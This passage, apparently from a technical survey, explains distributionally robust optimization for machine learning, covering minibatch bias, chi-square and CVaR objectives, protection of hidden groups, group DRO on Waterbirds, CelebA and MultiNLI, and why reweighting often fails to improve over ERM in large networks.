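| Chi-square ball of radius r | √((1+r)/m) | r/ε³ | r/ε² |

The table omits logarithms, constants and the scale of the losses, and the gradient counts assume a convex loss. None of the counts depends on the number of examples or parameters. Computing the full gradient at every step takes on the order of n/ε² gradients, so the new method needs fewer for the ball once n is well above r/ε. The game of Namkoong and Duchi takes about (1 + rn)/ε² gradients in this notation. Levy and colleagues describe this as optimal when r is of order 1/n and as worse than full gradients when r is 1 or more.

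The bounds on the bias are the best possible without further assumptions, because some all-or-nothing losses attain them up to constants and logarithmic factors. For many datasets, the bias is well below the bounds. With a hundred examples and r = 0.1, the bound for the ball is of order 0.1, whereas the bias in the example above is 0.0014. If the quantiles of the loss vary smoothly, the bias falls like 1/m for all three objectives.

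### Removing most of the bias with random batch sizes

Larger minibatches reduce the bias but require more computation per step. Levy and colleagues obtain the gradient counts in the table with a multilevel Monte Carlo estimator adapted from Blanchet and Glynn. The estimator usually draws a small batch and occasionally a very large one.

The estimator starts with the robust gradient of a base batch, say of 10 examples. It then draws a larger batch, doubling the base size once with probability ½, twice with probability ¼, and so on up to a limit. It computes the robust gradient of this batch and subtracts the average of the robust gradients of its two halves, which measures how much the last doubling changes the gradient. It divides this difference by the probability of having drawn that batch size and adds the result to the base gradient. On average, the corrections for all the doublings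 add up, so the estimator has the same expected value as the gradient of the largest possible batch. With a base of 10 and up to ten doublings, the largest batch has 10,240 examples, but the estimator draws only 110 on average.

The variance of this estimator can be controlled for CVaR and the chi-square penalty, but it may not be for the chi-square ball, where even the variance of an ordinary minibatch gradient need not fall as the minibatch grows. For the ball, Levy and colleagues instead use the fact that the robust risk is the minimum over λ of the penalised objective plus λr. They divide the possible values of λ into ranges that each span a factor of two, optimise θ and λ together in each range, and keep the best result. The smallest λ takes the most computation and accounts for the ε³ in the table. In 2020 it was an open question whether ε² is achievable for the ball.

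Plain minibatches did better in practice than the multilevel estimator, which has the better guarantee. Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained neural networks, using ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and a set of 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones. The minibatch bias was already small for most batches larger than 10, although the chi-square ball needed larger ones on the digits. The multilevel estimator has almost no bias, but its higher variance made it slower. Training with minibatches of 50 to 5,000 came within 2 per cent of the best value using 27 to 36 times fewer gradients than full-batch training on ImageNet, and 9 to 16 times fewer on the digits. With the chi-square penalty on ImageNet, reaching that level took 16.5 minutes with a batch size of 5,000 and 380 minutes with the full-batch method.

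Compared with ERM, robust training also reduced the loss on the worst subgroup of digits by 17.5 to 27 per cent, with hardly any increase in the average loss. On ImageNet, the loss on the ten worst classes fell by 5 to 10 per cent and their accuracy rose by about 4 points, but the average loss rose by up to 10 per cent and average accuracy fell by about 1 point.

### Losses that are not convex

Much of this carries over to losses that are not convex in θ, as in deep networks. For a fixed θ, the weighted loss is linear in the weights whatever the loss function is, so the threshold rule and the dual form still hold. Levy and colleagues' bounds on the bias and variance of minibatches do not depend on convexity either. A modeller can therefore compute robust minibatch gradients for a neural network and bound how far the surrogate is from the robust risk.

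With the chi-square penalty and a smooth loss, the surrogate is also smooth, and its gradient estimates have bounded variance. Standard SGD theory then implies that training approaches points where the surrogate's gradient is close to zero. The robust risk at such a point may be far above its minimum, just as ordinary training may end far above the lowest average loss.

### A simulation that favours the robust estimator

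The variance paper has three experiments, all using full gradients and the chi-square ball. In the simulation, θ has 50 components and the loss is

ℓ(θ;X) = ½‖θ − v‖² + X·(θ − v),

where v is a fixed vector and each component of X is B or −B at random. The noise averages to zero, so the risk is ½‖θ − v‖² and the best θ is v. The loss at v is zero for every X, so the best model also has no variance, as in the median problem where the robust estimator beat ERM. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that this setting favours their method. Regularisation that pulls θ towards zero would move it away from v.

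The experiment used 1,200 repetitions for each of five sample sizes and four noise levels, and the robust estimator had the lower average risk in every setting. At B = 10 and n = 100, the average risk was 4.15 for ERM and 0.71 for the robust estimator. At n = 500 it was 0.84 for ERM and about 8 × 10⁻¹² for the robust estimator, which is zero apart from numerical error.

The sudden drop has a geometric explanation. The robust estimate is exactly v whenever some distribution in the ball makes the noise average to zero. The simulation used the cautious formula for ρ, which grows with the number of parameters and gives a value above 600 here. This makes the ball very large, so whether the estimate equals v depends mostly on whether any non-negative weights can cancel the noise. The probability that such weights exist is about one half for 100 random points in 50 dimensions and almost one for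 500 points.

The published risks for ERM are about a sixth of those implied by the described design, which gives a risk of 25 at B = 10 and n = 100. The simulation probably differed from its description in some detail, such as the distribution of X. This should not affect the ranking, because the robust estimator recovers v at any noise level once the sample is large enough.

### HIV-1 protease cleavage

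In the second experiment, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers to predict whether an HIV-1 enzyme will cut a given protein fragment in the middle. The dataset has 6,590 fragments, of which the enzyme cuts 1,360, and each fragment has 50,960 features. They trained the classifiers with the logistic loss on a random nine tenths of the data and tested them on the rest, repeating this 50 times. The table gives average test results with the sum of the parameters' absolute values limited to 100.

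| ρ | Logistic loss | Error, all | Error, rare class (cut) | Error, common class (not cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.171 | 6.39% | 18.79% | 3.17% |
| 100 | 0.176 | 5.92% | 17.04% | 3.02% |
| 1,000 | 0.194 | 5.92% | 16.33% | 3.20% |
| 10,000 | 0.303 | 5.67% | 14.65% | 3.32% |

In a test set of 659 fragments, using ρ = 10,000 instead of ERM gives about six fewer errors among the roughly 136 fragments that the enzyme cuts, and one more among the others. ERM makes most of its large errors on the cut fragments, which are the rare class. These errors contribute heavily to the variance, so the worst-case distribution gives them more weight.

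The logistic loss on the test data, however, rose at every step, so ERM did best on the quantity that the classifier was trained on and that the theorems bound. Duchi and Namkoong say that they cannot explain why the error rate fell at the same time. A possible reason is that avoiding large losses makes the classifier less confident everywhere. This raises its loss on easy fragments but does not change how it classifies them, because they stay on the same side of the boundary.

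The figures also do not look like a reduction in overfitting, because the gap between training and test error grew from 0.9 points for ERM to 3.3 points at ρ = 10,000. Training error fell much more than test error. The most successful radius was also far outside the range meant for sampling error. With about 5,930 training examples, ρ = 10,000 gives a radius of 1.7, large enough to raise the share of the rare class from 21 to 95 per cent. At ρ = 100 the share could rise only to 28 per cent.

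Duchi and Namkoong also compared robust training with limiting the size of the parameters. Classifiers trained with a tight limit did badly, whereas robust training gave a low error rate at every ρ they tried, from 100 to 100,000.

### News articles from Reuters

The third experiment uses 804,414 Reuters articles and 47,236 features, each recording whether a particular word occurs. An article can belong to any of four categories: Corporate, Economics, Government and Markets. Economics is the rarest, with 15 per cent of the articles, and Corporate is the most common, with 47 per cent. Duchi and Namkoong trained a classifier for each category on a tenth of the data and tested it on the other nine tenths, repeating this for each tenth.

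They measured precision, the share of articles assigned to a category that belong in it, and recall, the share of the category's articles that the classifier finds.

| ρ | Economics precision | Economics recall | Corporate precision | Corporate recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 89.0% | 67.6% | 93.6% | 90.3% |
| 1,000 | 87.8% | 70.4% | 93.3% | 90.9% |
| 10,000 | 87.6% | 72.4% | 93.6% | 91.5% |
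| 100,000 | 86.6% | 76.8% | 94.2% | 92.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 74.8% | 79.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |

Out of every 1,000 Economics articles, the robust classifier with ρ = 100,000 found 92 more than ERM did, but also raised about 36 more false alarms. Increasing ρ to a million added only another 29 articles and about 150 false alarms. Precision and recall for the common category also improved slightly up to ρ = 100,000. Recall rose from 90.5 to 92.2 per cent for Government and from 88.8 to 91.5 per cent for Markets, with almost no change in precision. As with the protein fragments, the average logistic loss increased.

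Neither experiment on real data tests the obvious alternatives of giving the rare class more weight by hand or lowering the probability threshold for assigning an article to it. Either might achieve much of the same gain when the rare class has a label. The worst-case weights are chosen without using such labels to identify important examples, so they can also help when nobody has recorded which examples belong to a group on which the model performs poorly.

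## 2018 to 2021: a fixed radius against changes in the population

In the protein experiment, the radius that worked best was too large to be a margin for sampling error, but it helped the rare class. From 2018, several papers aimed for this kind of protection by using a fixed radius r. The robust risk then no longer approaches the ordinary risk as the sample grows, so the robust model and the ERM model can differ even with unlimited data.

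At such a radius, the variance formula is often only an upper bound. For r = 2, it is exact only if no loss is more than half a standard deviation below the average, and most losses with a wide spread do not meet this condition.

### Hidden groups and the radius that covers them

Suppose one office receives a fifth of a company's emails, but nobody has recorded which emails they are. Let α be the office's share, Q the distribution of its emails and Q′ that of all the others, so that the whole population is P = αQ + (1−α)Q′. Since αQ can never exceed P, the ratio L = dQ/dP is at most 1/α. The average of L under P is one, so the average of L² is at most 1/α, and the chi-square divergence satisfies

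D(Q‖P) = ½·(E_P[L²] − 1) ≤ ½·(1/α − 1).

Any group with share α therefore lies within this radius, whoever its members are. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind the variance formula, its mean loss is at most

R(θ) + √((1−α)/α)·σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the loss in the population. For α = 0.2 the radius is 2 and the limit is two standard deviations above the mean. Filter B, with a mean loss of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, has a limit of 1. The group consisting of all its errors reaches that limit.

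The limit is usually looser. If losses follow a normal distribution, the mean loss of the worst fifth of the population is 1.40 standard deviations above the overall mean, while the robust risk at r = 2 is 1.52 standard deviations above the overall mean. The robust risk is higher because the ball also contains distributions that multiply some weights by more than five.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses a larger ball. Its proof replaces (L−1)² with its largest possible value, which is (1/α−1)² for α up to one half. The divergence includes a factor of ½, so the radius is ½(1/α−1)².

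| Smallest share to protect | Sufficient radius | Limit on the group's mean loss | Radius of Hashimoto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 standard deviation above the mean | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 10% | 4.5 | 3 | 40.5 |
| 1% | 49.5 | 9.95 | 4,900.5 |

A radius of 8 covers every group that makes up at least one seventeenth of the population, so a modeller who wants to protect groups of 20 per cent or more also protects groups as small as 6 per cent. If losses are normally distributed, this raises the robust risk from 1.52 to 2.10 standard deviations above the mean. The multiplier in the paper's dual formula corresponds to a radius of 16, which is even more cautious.

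### A family of divergences and its price in data

Duchi and Namkoong developed the general theory in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance*, which appeared in the *Annals of Statistics* in 2021. They use the Cressie–Read family of divergences, with

φ_k(t) = (t^k − k·t + k − 1) / (k(k−1)).

The chi-square divergence is the case k = 2, and KL is the limit as k approaches 1. For large t, the function defining the divergence grows like t^k, so a smaller k lets a distribution put more weight on a few points at the same radius. The dual form raises the amount by which each loss exceeds the threshold to the power k* = k/(k−1), which is 2 for chi-square and 3 for k = 1.5. As k goes to infinity, this power falls to 1, as in CVaR.

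For bounded losses and a class of models of limited complexity, the trained model's robust risk exceeds the lowest achievable one by an amount of order

n^(−1/max(k*, 2)),

up to logarithmic factors. Duchi and Namkoong also prove that no method can improve on this dependence on n for every distribution. Halving the error takes about 4 times as much data for k ≥ 2, 8 times for k = 1.5 and 64 times for k = 1.2.

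The lower bound comes from losses that are rare and large. Suppose one email in 10,000 has a loss of 1 and the rest have a loss of 0. The ordinary risk is 0.0001. At r = 2, the robust risk is 0.020 for the chi-square divergence and 0.063 for k = 1.5. A sample of 10,000 emails contains no email with a loss of 1 about 37 per cent of the time, and both estimates are then zero. Missing a rare event causes a larger error when the ball can put more weight on it, as it can for k = 1.5.

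For chi-square the rate is the usual 1/√n, but the constants in the upper bound are large. With losses between 0 and 1, r = 2, 10,000 emails and 95 per cent confidence, the bound on the error of a single model's robust risk is 5.2, which is useless. It falls to 0.1 at about 45 million emails. These bounds are for the least favourable distribution. Duchi and Namkoong show that, for a given distribution and a smooth enough problem, the estimated parameters converge at the same 1/√n rate with a normal limit, from which a modeller can compute confidence intervals.

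A fixed radius does not always change the best model. In linear regression with squared loss, suppose the linear model is correct and the noise is symmetric with a single peak. The true parameters then minimise the probability that the loss exceeds any given threshold, so they also minimise the robust risk for every φ-divergence and every radius.

The answer does change when the population is a mixture. Suppose 90 per cent of people have values around 0 and the rest have values around 10, with the same normal noise, and the modeller fits one number with squared loss. ERM gives 1. If the modeller minimises CVaR instead, the answer approaches 5 as the protected share shrinks towards zero, and 5 fits both groups equally well. The method does not need group labels to reach this answer.

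### Digits, crime rates and dog breeds

The experiments in the same paper mostly compare ERM with the chi-square ball. In the largest experiment, Duchi and Namkoong replaced between 0 and 10 per cent of 60,000 handwritten digits with typed ones and trained a classifier on features from a small neural network. The classifier had no information about which digits were typed. The table gives its error rates on typed digits.

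| Typed share in training | All digits, ERM | All digits, r = 50 | Digit 9, ERM | Digit 9, r = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 17.35% | 16.78% | 30.12% | 25.98% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% | 21.95% | 17.03% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% | 10.73% | 5.81% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% | 3.44% | 0.59% |

On handwritten digits, the error stayed below 1 per cent and rose by at most 0.2 points. The guarantee for a radius of 50 covers groups of 1 per cent or more, so it does not cover the gain at 0.1 per cent. When the training data contained no typed digits, reweighting had none to emphasise, and the overall gain was small. The error on the digit 6 rose from 35.6 to 38.4 per cent in this case.

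The second experiment predicts violent crime rates in 2,118 communities from 122 attributes, with absolute error as the loss. Over 50 random splits, as the radius grew, the median error rose slowly and the largest error fell. Limits on the size of the parameters did not produce this pattern.

In the third experiment, Duchi and Namkoong trained classifiers to recognise 120 dog breeds from 12,000 photographs, counting an answer as correct if the true breed was among the five highest-scoring ones. On the hardest breed, accuracy was 17 per cent for the robust classifier and 3 per cent for ERM. Average accuracy was also higher for the robust classifier, at 38 per cent compared with 28 per cent. Trading accuracy on easy breeds for accuracy on hard ones would not have raised the average. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the robust objective also reduced overfitting, so the experiment is only weak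 evidence that the objective protects hard groups.

Duchi and Namkoong show the trade-off more clearly in a small simulation. They trained linear classifiers on 100 points with r = 0.5, then rotated the true boundary between the classes. Without rotation, ERM had the lowest average loss and k = 1.5, the most cautious setting, had the highest. Under a large rotation, the order reversed.

### When badly served users leave

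Hashimoto and colleagues add a reason to protect small groups, one that appears only when a model is retrained over time. If a speech recogniser keeps misunderstanding people with certain accents, some of them may stop using it. The next version is then trained on less of their speech and may serve those who remain even worse.

In their model, group k has λ_k expected users in a given round. A fraction ν(R_k) of them stay, where R_k is the group's risk and ν is a decreasing function, and b_k new users arrive:

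next λ_k = λ_k·ν(R_k) + b_k.

In a simple example, every user in one group has the value Z = −1 and every user in the other has Z = 1. The loss is (θ−Z)². Each round, a group with risk R keeps a fraction e^(−R) of its users and gains 1,000 new ones. If the groups are equally large, ERM chooses θ = 0, both have a risk of 1, and each settles at about 1,582 users. This balance is fair but unstable. If chance changes the group sizes to 1,600 and 1,564, θ moves slightly towards the larger group, and the next round has about 1,602 and 1,562 users. The gap grows by roughly a tenth each round, and θ eventually approaches the larger group's value.

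For K groups of equal size and equal risk, Hashimoto and colleagues show that such a balance is unstable under ERM if the largest eigenvalue of G·H⁻¹·Gᵀ exceeds

K·(1 − ν) / (−ν′).

The rows of G are the gradients of the groups' risks, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average risk, and ν′ is the slope of the retention function at the shared risk. The eigenvalue measures how much a small change in the groups' shares changes their risks. The other side is small when many users leave after a small increase in risk. In the example, the two sides are 4 and 3.44. With the absolute loss |θ−Z|, the ERM solution jumps to the larger group's value as soon as the group sizes differ, so no retention function can stabilise it.

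A low robust risk can prevent the decline because it limits the risk of every group above a given share. Suppose a group makes up at least 20 per cent of current users and 30 per cent of new ones, no group retains more than 90 per cent of its members, and the total number of users is at most ten times the number arriving each round. The group's share then stays above 20 per cent as long as it retains at least 85 per cent of its members. If the fraction leaving equals the risk, a robust risk below 0.15 ensures this. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the corresponding general condition is hard to verify in practice, and robust training cannot guarantee that any model meets it.

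They tested the idea on a simulated classification task with two groups. The best linear classifier for one group is right only half the time on the other, although another boundary serves both well. ERM began near that boundary, but in most runs the minority's accuracy fell rapidly after about 300 rounds. Robust training kept it at about 80 per cent, and at 75 per cent even when the minority made up only 1 per cent of the users.

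The other test used a text autocomplete system trained on 366,361 tweets in two estimated dialects, African-American English and Standard American English. Crowd workers retyped ten tweets in one dialect with the system's help, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether they would use it again. The study collected 1,000 responses across ten systems with different training methods and mixes of dialects. Hashimoto and colleagues used the answers to simulate how the user base would change. For the minority dialect, robust training raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the majority dialect.

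These figures are less direct evidence than a field trial would provide, because the researchers assigned dialects to workers who did not necessarily speak them, and nobody left a service. The workers' comments also suggest that they valued correct suggestions for slang more than for common words, so satisfaction depended partly on something the training loss did not measure.

### The charge of excessive pessimism

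A ball of radius 2 covers every group that makes up a fifth of the population, including groups of people or emails that share only a bad outcome. With a loss that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, the worst-case distribution gives more weight to the errors. If the error rate is p, the robust risk is p + 2√(p(1−p)) for p up to 0.2 and 1 above that. This never falls as p rises, so it ranks classifiers as ERM does, except that all classifiers with error rates above 20 per cent are tied. Hashimoto and colleagues credit a related observation to Hu and colleagues (2018). Any benefit for classification has to come from losses that distinguish between small and large mistakes, such as the logistic loss.

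Label noise causes the same problem for other losses. If annotators mislabel emails at random, some emails have a high loss under any good filter, and training with a fixed ball gives those emails more weight. Classical robust statistics would reduce the influence of such outliers. Hashimoto and colleagues note that an adversary could also create high-loss examples that resemble a minority group, and they leave open whether one method can both protect unknown groups and resist outliers. They consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, because the groups it implicitly protects may not match those that have suffered discrimination.

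### Groups defined by their features

*Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) responds by restricting which groups are considered. Each data point consists of features X, such as the text of an email, and a label Y. The worst case is taken only over changes in the distribution of X, while the distribution of Y given X stays fixed. A group may therefore consist of emails in a particular dialect, but not of emails that happened to receive a wrong label.

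The worst-case risk over groups with a share of at least α is then the CVaR at level α of the conditional risk E[ℓ(θ;X,Y) | X], not of the loss itself. Suppose random labelling errors make a filter wrong on 20 per cent of emails, whatever the text. The conditional risk is 0.2 everywhere, so every group defined by text has a risk of 0.2, even though the worst fifth of individual outcomes has a mean loss of 1.

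One of the paper's examples shows how noise can hide a real minority. The model predicts Y as θX with absolute loss. For 85 per cent of the data, X is uniform between 0 and 1 and Y is X plus standard normal noise. For the other 15 per cent, X is uniform between −1 and 0 and Y is exactly −X. A slope of 1 is best for the majority, with an average loss of 0.80 for the majority and 1 for the minority. At this slope, the worst 15 per cent of individual outcomes has a mean loss of 1.90, and about three quarters of these outcomes are noisy majority points. When the worst 15 per cent is chosen by X alone, its mean loss is 1.16, and it includes the minority points with the lowest X, where a different slope would help.

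The difficulty is that the conditional risk is unknown if each X occurs only once. Where several annotators can label the same item, the modeller can average the loss over their labels. With n items and m labels each, the error in the worst-case risk of a given model is then of order 1/√n + 1/√m. Without repeated labels, Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong assume that the conditional risk changes at a rate of at most L as X varies, so that similar items have similar expected losses. In the version they prefer, they minimise over θ, η and non-negative numbers B_ij the objective

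(1/α)·[ √( (1/n)·Σ_i (ℓ_i − (1/n)·Σ_j(B_ij − B_ji) − η)₊² ) + (L/(εn²))·Σ_ij ‖X_i − X_j‖·B_ij ] + η,

where ε is a small tuning constant that also sets a lower limit on the bracket. The number B_ij moves some of the loss from example i to example j, at a cost proportional to the distance between them. An isolated high loss can spread cheaply over its neighbours, while a cluster of high losses has to move much further. If L is infinite, nothing moves and the objective is the ordinary robust one. If L = 0, moving is free and the method reduces to ERM.

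This version is still conservative, because by the chi-square argument a factor of 1/√α would be enough in place of 1/α. The larger factor also covers groups with a share as small as α², which is 9 per cent when the modeller sets α to 30 per cent.

The statistical guarantee weakens quickly as the number of features d grows. The excess worst-case risk, measured against the best value of this upper bound, falls with sample size n like n^(−1/(d+1)), so halving it with ten features takes about 2,000 times as much data. The estimate works better as an upper limit on the risk, where its error is of order n^(−1/4) for any number of features.

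Simulations based on the same example were more encouraging. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong trained their method with α = 0.3, although the true minority was 15 per cent, and evaluated it on the worst 5 per cent. With up to ten features and at least about 500 examples, it did substantially better than the ordinary robust objective. With 50 features, it did worse at 100 examples but beat both ERM and the ordinary robust objective above 1,000 examples. Its loss stayed within 1.2 times that of an ideal model for every group size they tested. However, they tuned L/ε on 1,000 extra examples with 100 labels each, which few real projects could obtain, although the method tolerated errors of several orders of magnitude in this parameter. They also report gains on unseen groups in predicting word similarity, wine quality and reoffending.

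Holding the distribution of Y given X fixed can be too optimistic. When X is the type of crime and Y is reoffending, for example, income and location may affect Y and differ between groups. The paper therefore allows unmeasured factors to change the conditional risk by up to δ. At δ = 0 the groups depend only on X, and as δ grows the method approaches the ordinary robust objective. In simulations with a hidden factor, the best δ tended to increase with the factor's true influence.

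### Choosing the radius

To protect hidden groups, the modeller can choose the smallest population share to protect and compute the radius from it. For other shifts, Duchi and Namkoong test two heuristics for choosing k and r. The first sorts the training data by the value of Y, divides it into five equal bins and holds back a fifth of each. It then selects the k and r with the lowest loss on the worst held-back part. The second tunes k and r on a small sample from a group known to do badly. In a simulation, tuning on 100 observations from one such group led to good performance on a more extreme group that never appeared in training. Neither heuristic extends the formal guarantee beyond the chosen ball.

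Knowledge about likely shifts can also determine the radius. In *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025), the modeller estimates how likely each feature is to change. These estimates determine how heavily the ambiguity set penalises each change, and a hypothesis test sets the radius. In the paper's experiments, the calibrated model still performed well when the estimates were imprecise.

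Setting the radius too small has different effects from setting it too large. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) compares DRO with robust satisficing, which fixes an acceptable loss and limits how fast the expected loss can exceed it as the distribution changes. Satisficing can do better when the DRO radius is well below the true shift. DRO does better once its radius covers the shift, but its performance worsens if the radius is much too large, because training then guards against larger shifts than the one that occurs.

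*Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) chooses the radius by how often the robust objective covers the average loss on a fixed set of data batches, rather than by the lowest validation loss. It recomputes the decision for each candidate radius. The candidates need not shrink as n grows. If they did, a persistent error in the model would eventually exceed every candidate radius. This check can detect a radius that is too small for the variation in the available batches, but a future population may differ from all of them.

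## Robust objectives in large neural networks: what they change and what they do not

The radius makes no difference if every training example has the same loss. Large neural networks often come close to this, because they have enough parameters to fit every example. Suppose a network's loss on each training email is between 0 and 0.001. No reweighting of these emails can give an expected loss above 0.001, so the robust risk is within 0.001 of the average at any radius. The variance penalty is also nearly zero, because the losses barely vary.

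The worst-case weights may be far from equal even when every training loss is small. Dividing every loss by 1,000 leaves the chi-square weights unchanged, so robust training continues to emphasise the same examples. But a network with zero loss on every training example minimises both the average and the robust risk, so the objective does not determine which of the many such networks training will reach. Some of them may do badly on new examples from a rare group, and reweighting the training losses cannot reveal this because they are all zero.

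### Group DRO with and without regularisation

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studied group DRO, which minimises the largest average loss among groups defined in advance. Its ambiguity set contains every mixture of these groups, and the worst mixture puts all its weight on a single group. Training requires a group label for every example, but the trained model does not need one to make predictions.

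The algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and alternates between two updates. With L_g as the current average loss of group g and ν as a step size, it first sets

q_g ← q_g·exp(ν·L_g) / Σ_h q_h·exp(ν·L_h),

and then moves θ against the gradient of Σ q_g·L_g. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, one update with ν = 1 changes the weights to 0.27 and 0.73. If the losses stay the same, a second update gives 0.12 and 0.88. In practice the algorithm estimates the losses from small samples, and a training run takes less than 5 per cent longer than ordinary SGD. For convex, bounded losses, the error of the averaged parameters falls like 1/√T after T steps.

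Each of the three datasets has a misleading shortcut. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most waterbirds appear against water. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and the smallest group consists of 1,521 pairs in which the second sentence contains such a word but follows from the first.

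The table gives test accuracy on the worst group.

| Dataset | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty on parameter size | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | Standard | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | Strong penalty on parameter size | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
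| MultiNLI | Standard | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard settings, both methods classified at least 99 per cent of the training examples correctly in every group. The errors on the worst group therefore came from poor generalisation, which a training objective already near its minimum cannot correct. Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does not help under these conditions, although their figures for Waterbirds show a gain of 17 points.

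A strong penalty or early stopping prevents the network from fitting every training example, so it makes some errors. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, ERM gave a better average but left training accuracy on the worst group at 36 per cent, while group DRO kept it at 97.5 per cent. Regularisation also narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy, so most of this advantage carried over to new images.

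The largest differences in the table overstate the benefit, because strong regularisation made ERM worse than it was with standard settings. In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned each method separately. Worst-group accuracy then rose from 63.7 per cent with ERM to 91.4 per cent with group DRO on Waterbirds, from 47.8 to 88.9 per cent on CelebA, and from 66.4 to 77.7 per cent on MultiNLI. Average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower with group DRO.

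Drawing examples from every group equally often, a simpler method than group DRO, reached 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 83.3 per cent on CelebA. Most of the improvement on images therefore came from giving small groups more weight, which does not require a worst-case objective. On MultiNLI, however, equal sampling reached only 64.8 per cent, less than ERM. For convex losses, the group DRO solution also minimises the weighted average loss for some fixed set of group weights, but finding those weights means solving the robust problem. For non-convex losses, such weights may not exist. In a two-point example, group DRO achieves a worst loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting leads to a worst loss of 1.

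Small groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test performance. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to the loss of each group, where n_g is its size and C is a tunable constant. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of a group of 56 and 0.03 to that of a group of 3,500. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by about one point.

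### Why different weights can lead to the same network

In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) prove that, under certain conditions, a better choice of weights cannot help a network that fits all its data. They consider every method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss, including group DRO, φ-divergence DRO and ERM itself.

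The argument is simplest for squared loss and a linear model with more parameters than examples. Each gradient step adds a multiple of every example's feature vector to θ, and the weights affect only the multiples. Suppose one example has features (1, 0, 1) and target 1, and another has features (0, 1, 1) and target 0. If training starts from zero, θ always has the form

a·(1, 0, 1) + b·(0, 1, 1).

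Only a = ⅔ and b = −⅓ fit both examples, so training that brings both losses to zero must end at θ = (⅔, −⅓, ⅓), however the examples are weighted. Giving the first example 90 per cent of the weight changes only the path that training takes to this point.

Zhai and colleagues extend this to very wide, fully connected networks, which behave almost like linear models throughout training. With squared loss, a small learning rate and example weights that converge to positive values, the reweighted network's predictions approach those of the ERM network as the width grows. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the largest-margin classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example. This direction does not depend on the example weights either.

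Weak regularisation changes little. For a wide network with squared loss, if the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order √ε. In a small demonstration with six images of digits, ERM, fixed group weights and group DRO all reached the same linear model, with no penalty and with a weak one. A penalty 100 times stronger produced three different models, but the training loss no longer fell to zero.

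The theorems therefore do not contradict the gains from strong regularisation and early stopping, since both prevent the model from fitting every training example. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that early stopping can help on some easy tasks, but note that two large comparisons on more realistic data, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz and by Koh and colleagues, found little improvement over ERM even with early stopping. The theory may not carry over from very wide networks to ordinary ones, and its result for logistic loss does not extend to unregularised wide networks, because the linear approximation fails as the parameters grow.

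Since the solution that training reaches depends on the training examples and the starting point, Zhai and colleagues recommend collecting more data or starting from a better pretrained network. One can also change the loss. A loss that falls polynomially with the margin, instead of exponentially like the logistic loss, makes the final linear classifier depend on the weights given to the training examples. Other modified losses require larger margins for smaller groups.

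### Robust in loss but not in error rate

Robust objectives have another problem in classification, which does not depend on the model fitting every training example. As noted earlier, with the zero-one loss, the robust risk ranks classifiers in the same order as ERM does, apart from ties. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016; final version 2018) shows that the problem can persist with the smoother losses used in training.

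Suppose 70 per cent of emails with a certain text are spam, but a filter labels them all as not spam. Its logistic loss is then high on 70 per cent of these emails and low on the other 30 per cent. Reversing the sign of the filter's output swaps the two losses, so only 30 per cent have the high loss. This cannot increase the robust risk at any radius. If the model can make this change for any text without affecting its other predictions, some solution of the robust problem gives the more common label for every text, as ERM does.

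This result assumes that the model can represent any function, that the modeller knows the true distribution, and that φ is differentiable. It covers common losses such as the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. Under these assumptions, returning the ERM classifier is not a failure if only the distribution of texts changes, because the most common label for each text stays the same, and so does the best classifier. The objection matters when the labels change for a given text. The theorem does not cover models too simple to be right everywhere, and robust training can change which region such a model gets wrong.

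Hu and colleagues also show that robust training is equivalent to ERM with a steeper loss for limited models and finite samples, including deep networks with a single numerical output. For the chi-square divergence, the worst-case weights are proportional to (ℓ_i − η)₊. The weighted gradient is zero at a robust solution, which is also the condition for a stationary point of ERM with the loss ½(ℓ − η)₊², if η is held at its final value. The steeper loss can give a different classifier from the original loss, but it makes training more sensitive to outliers.

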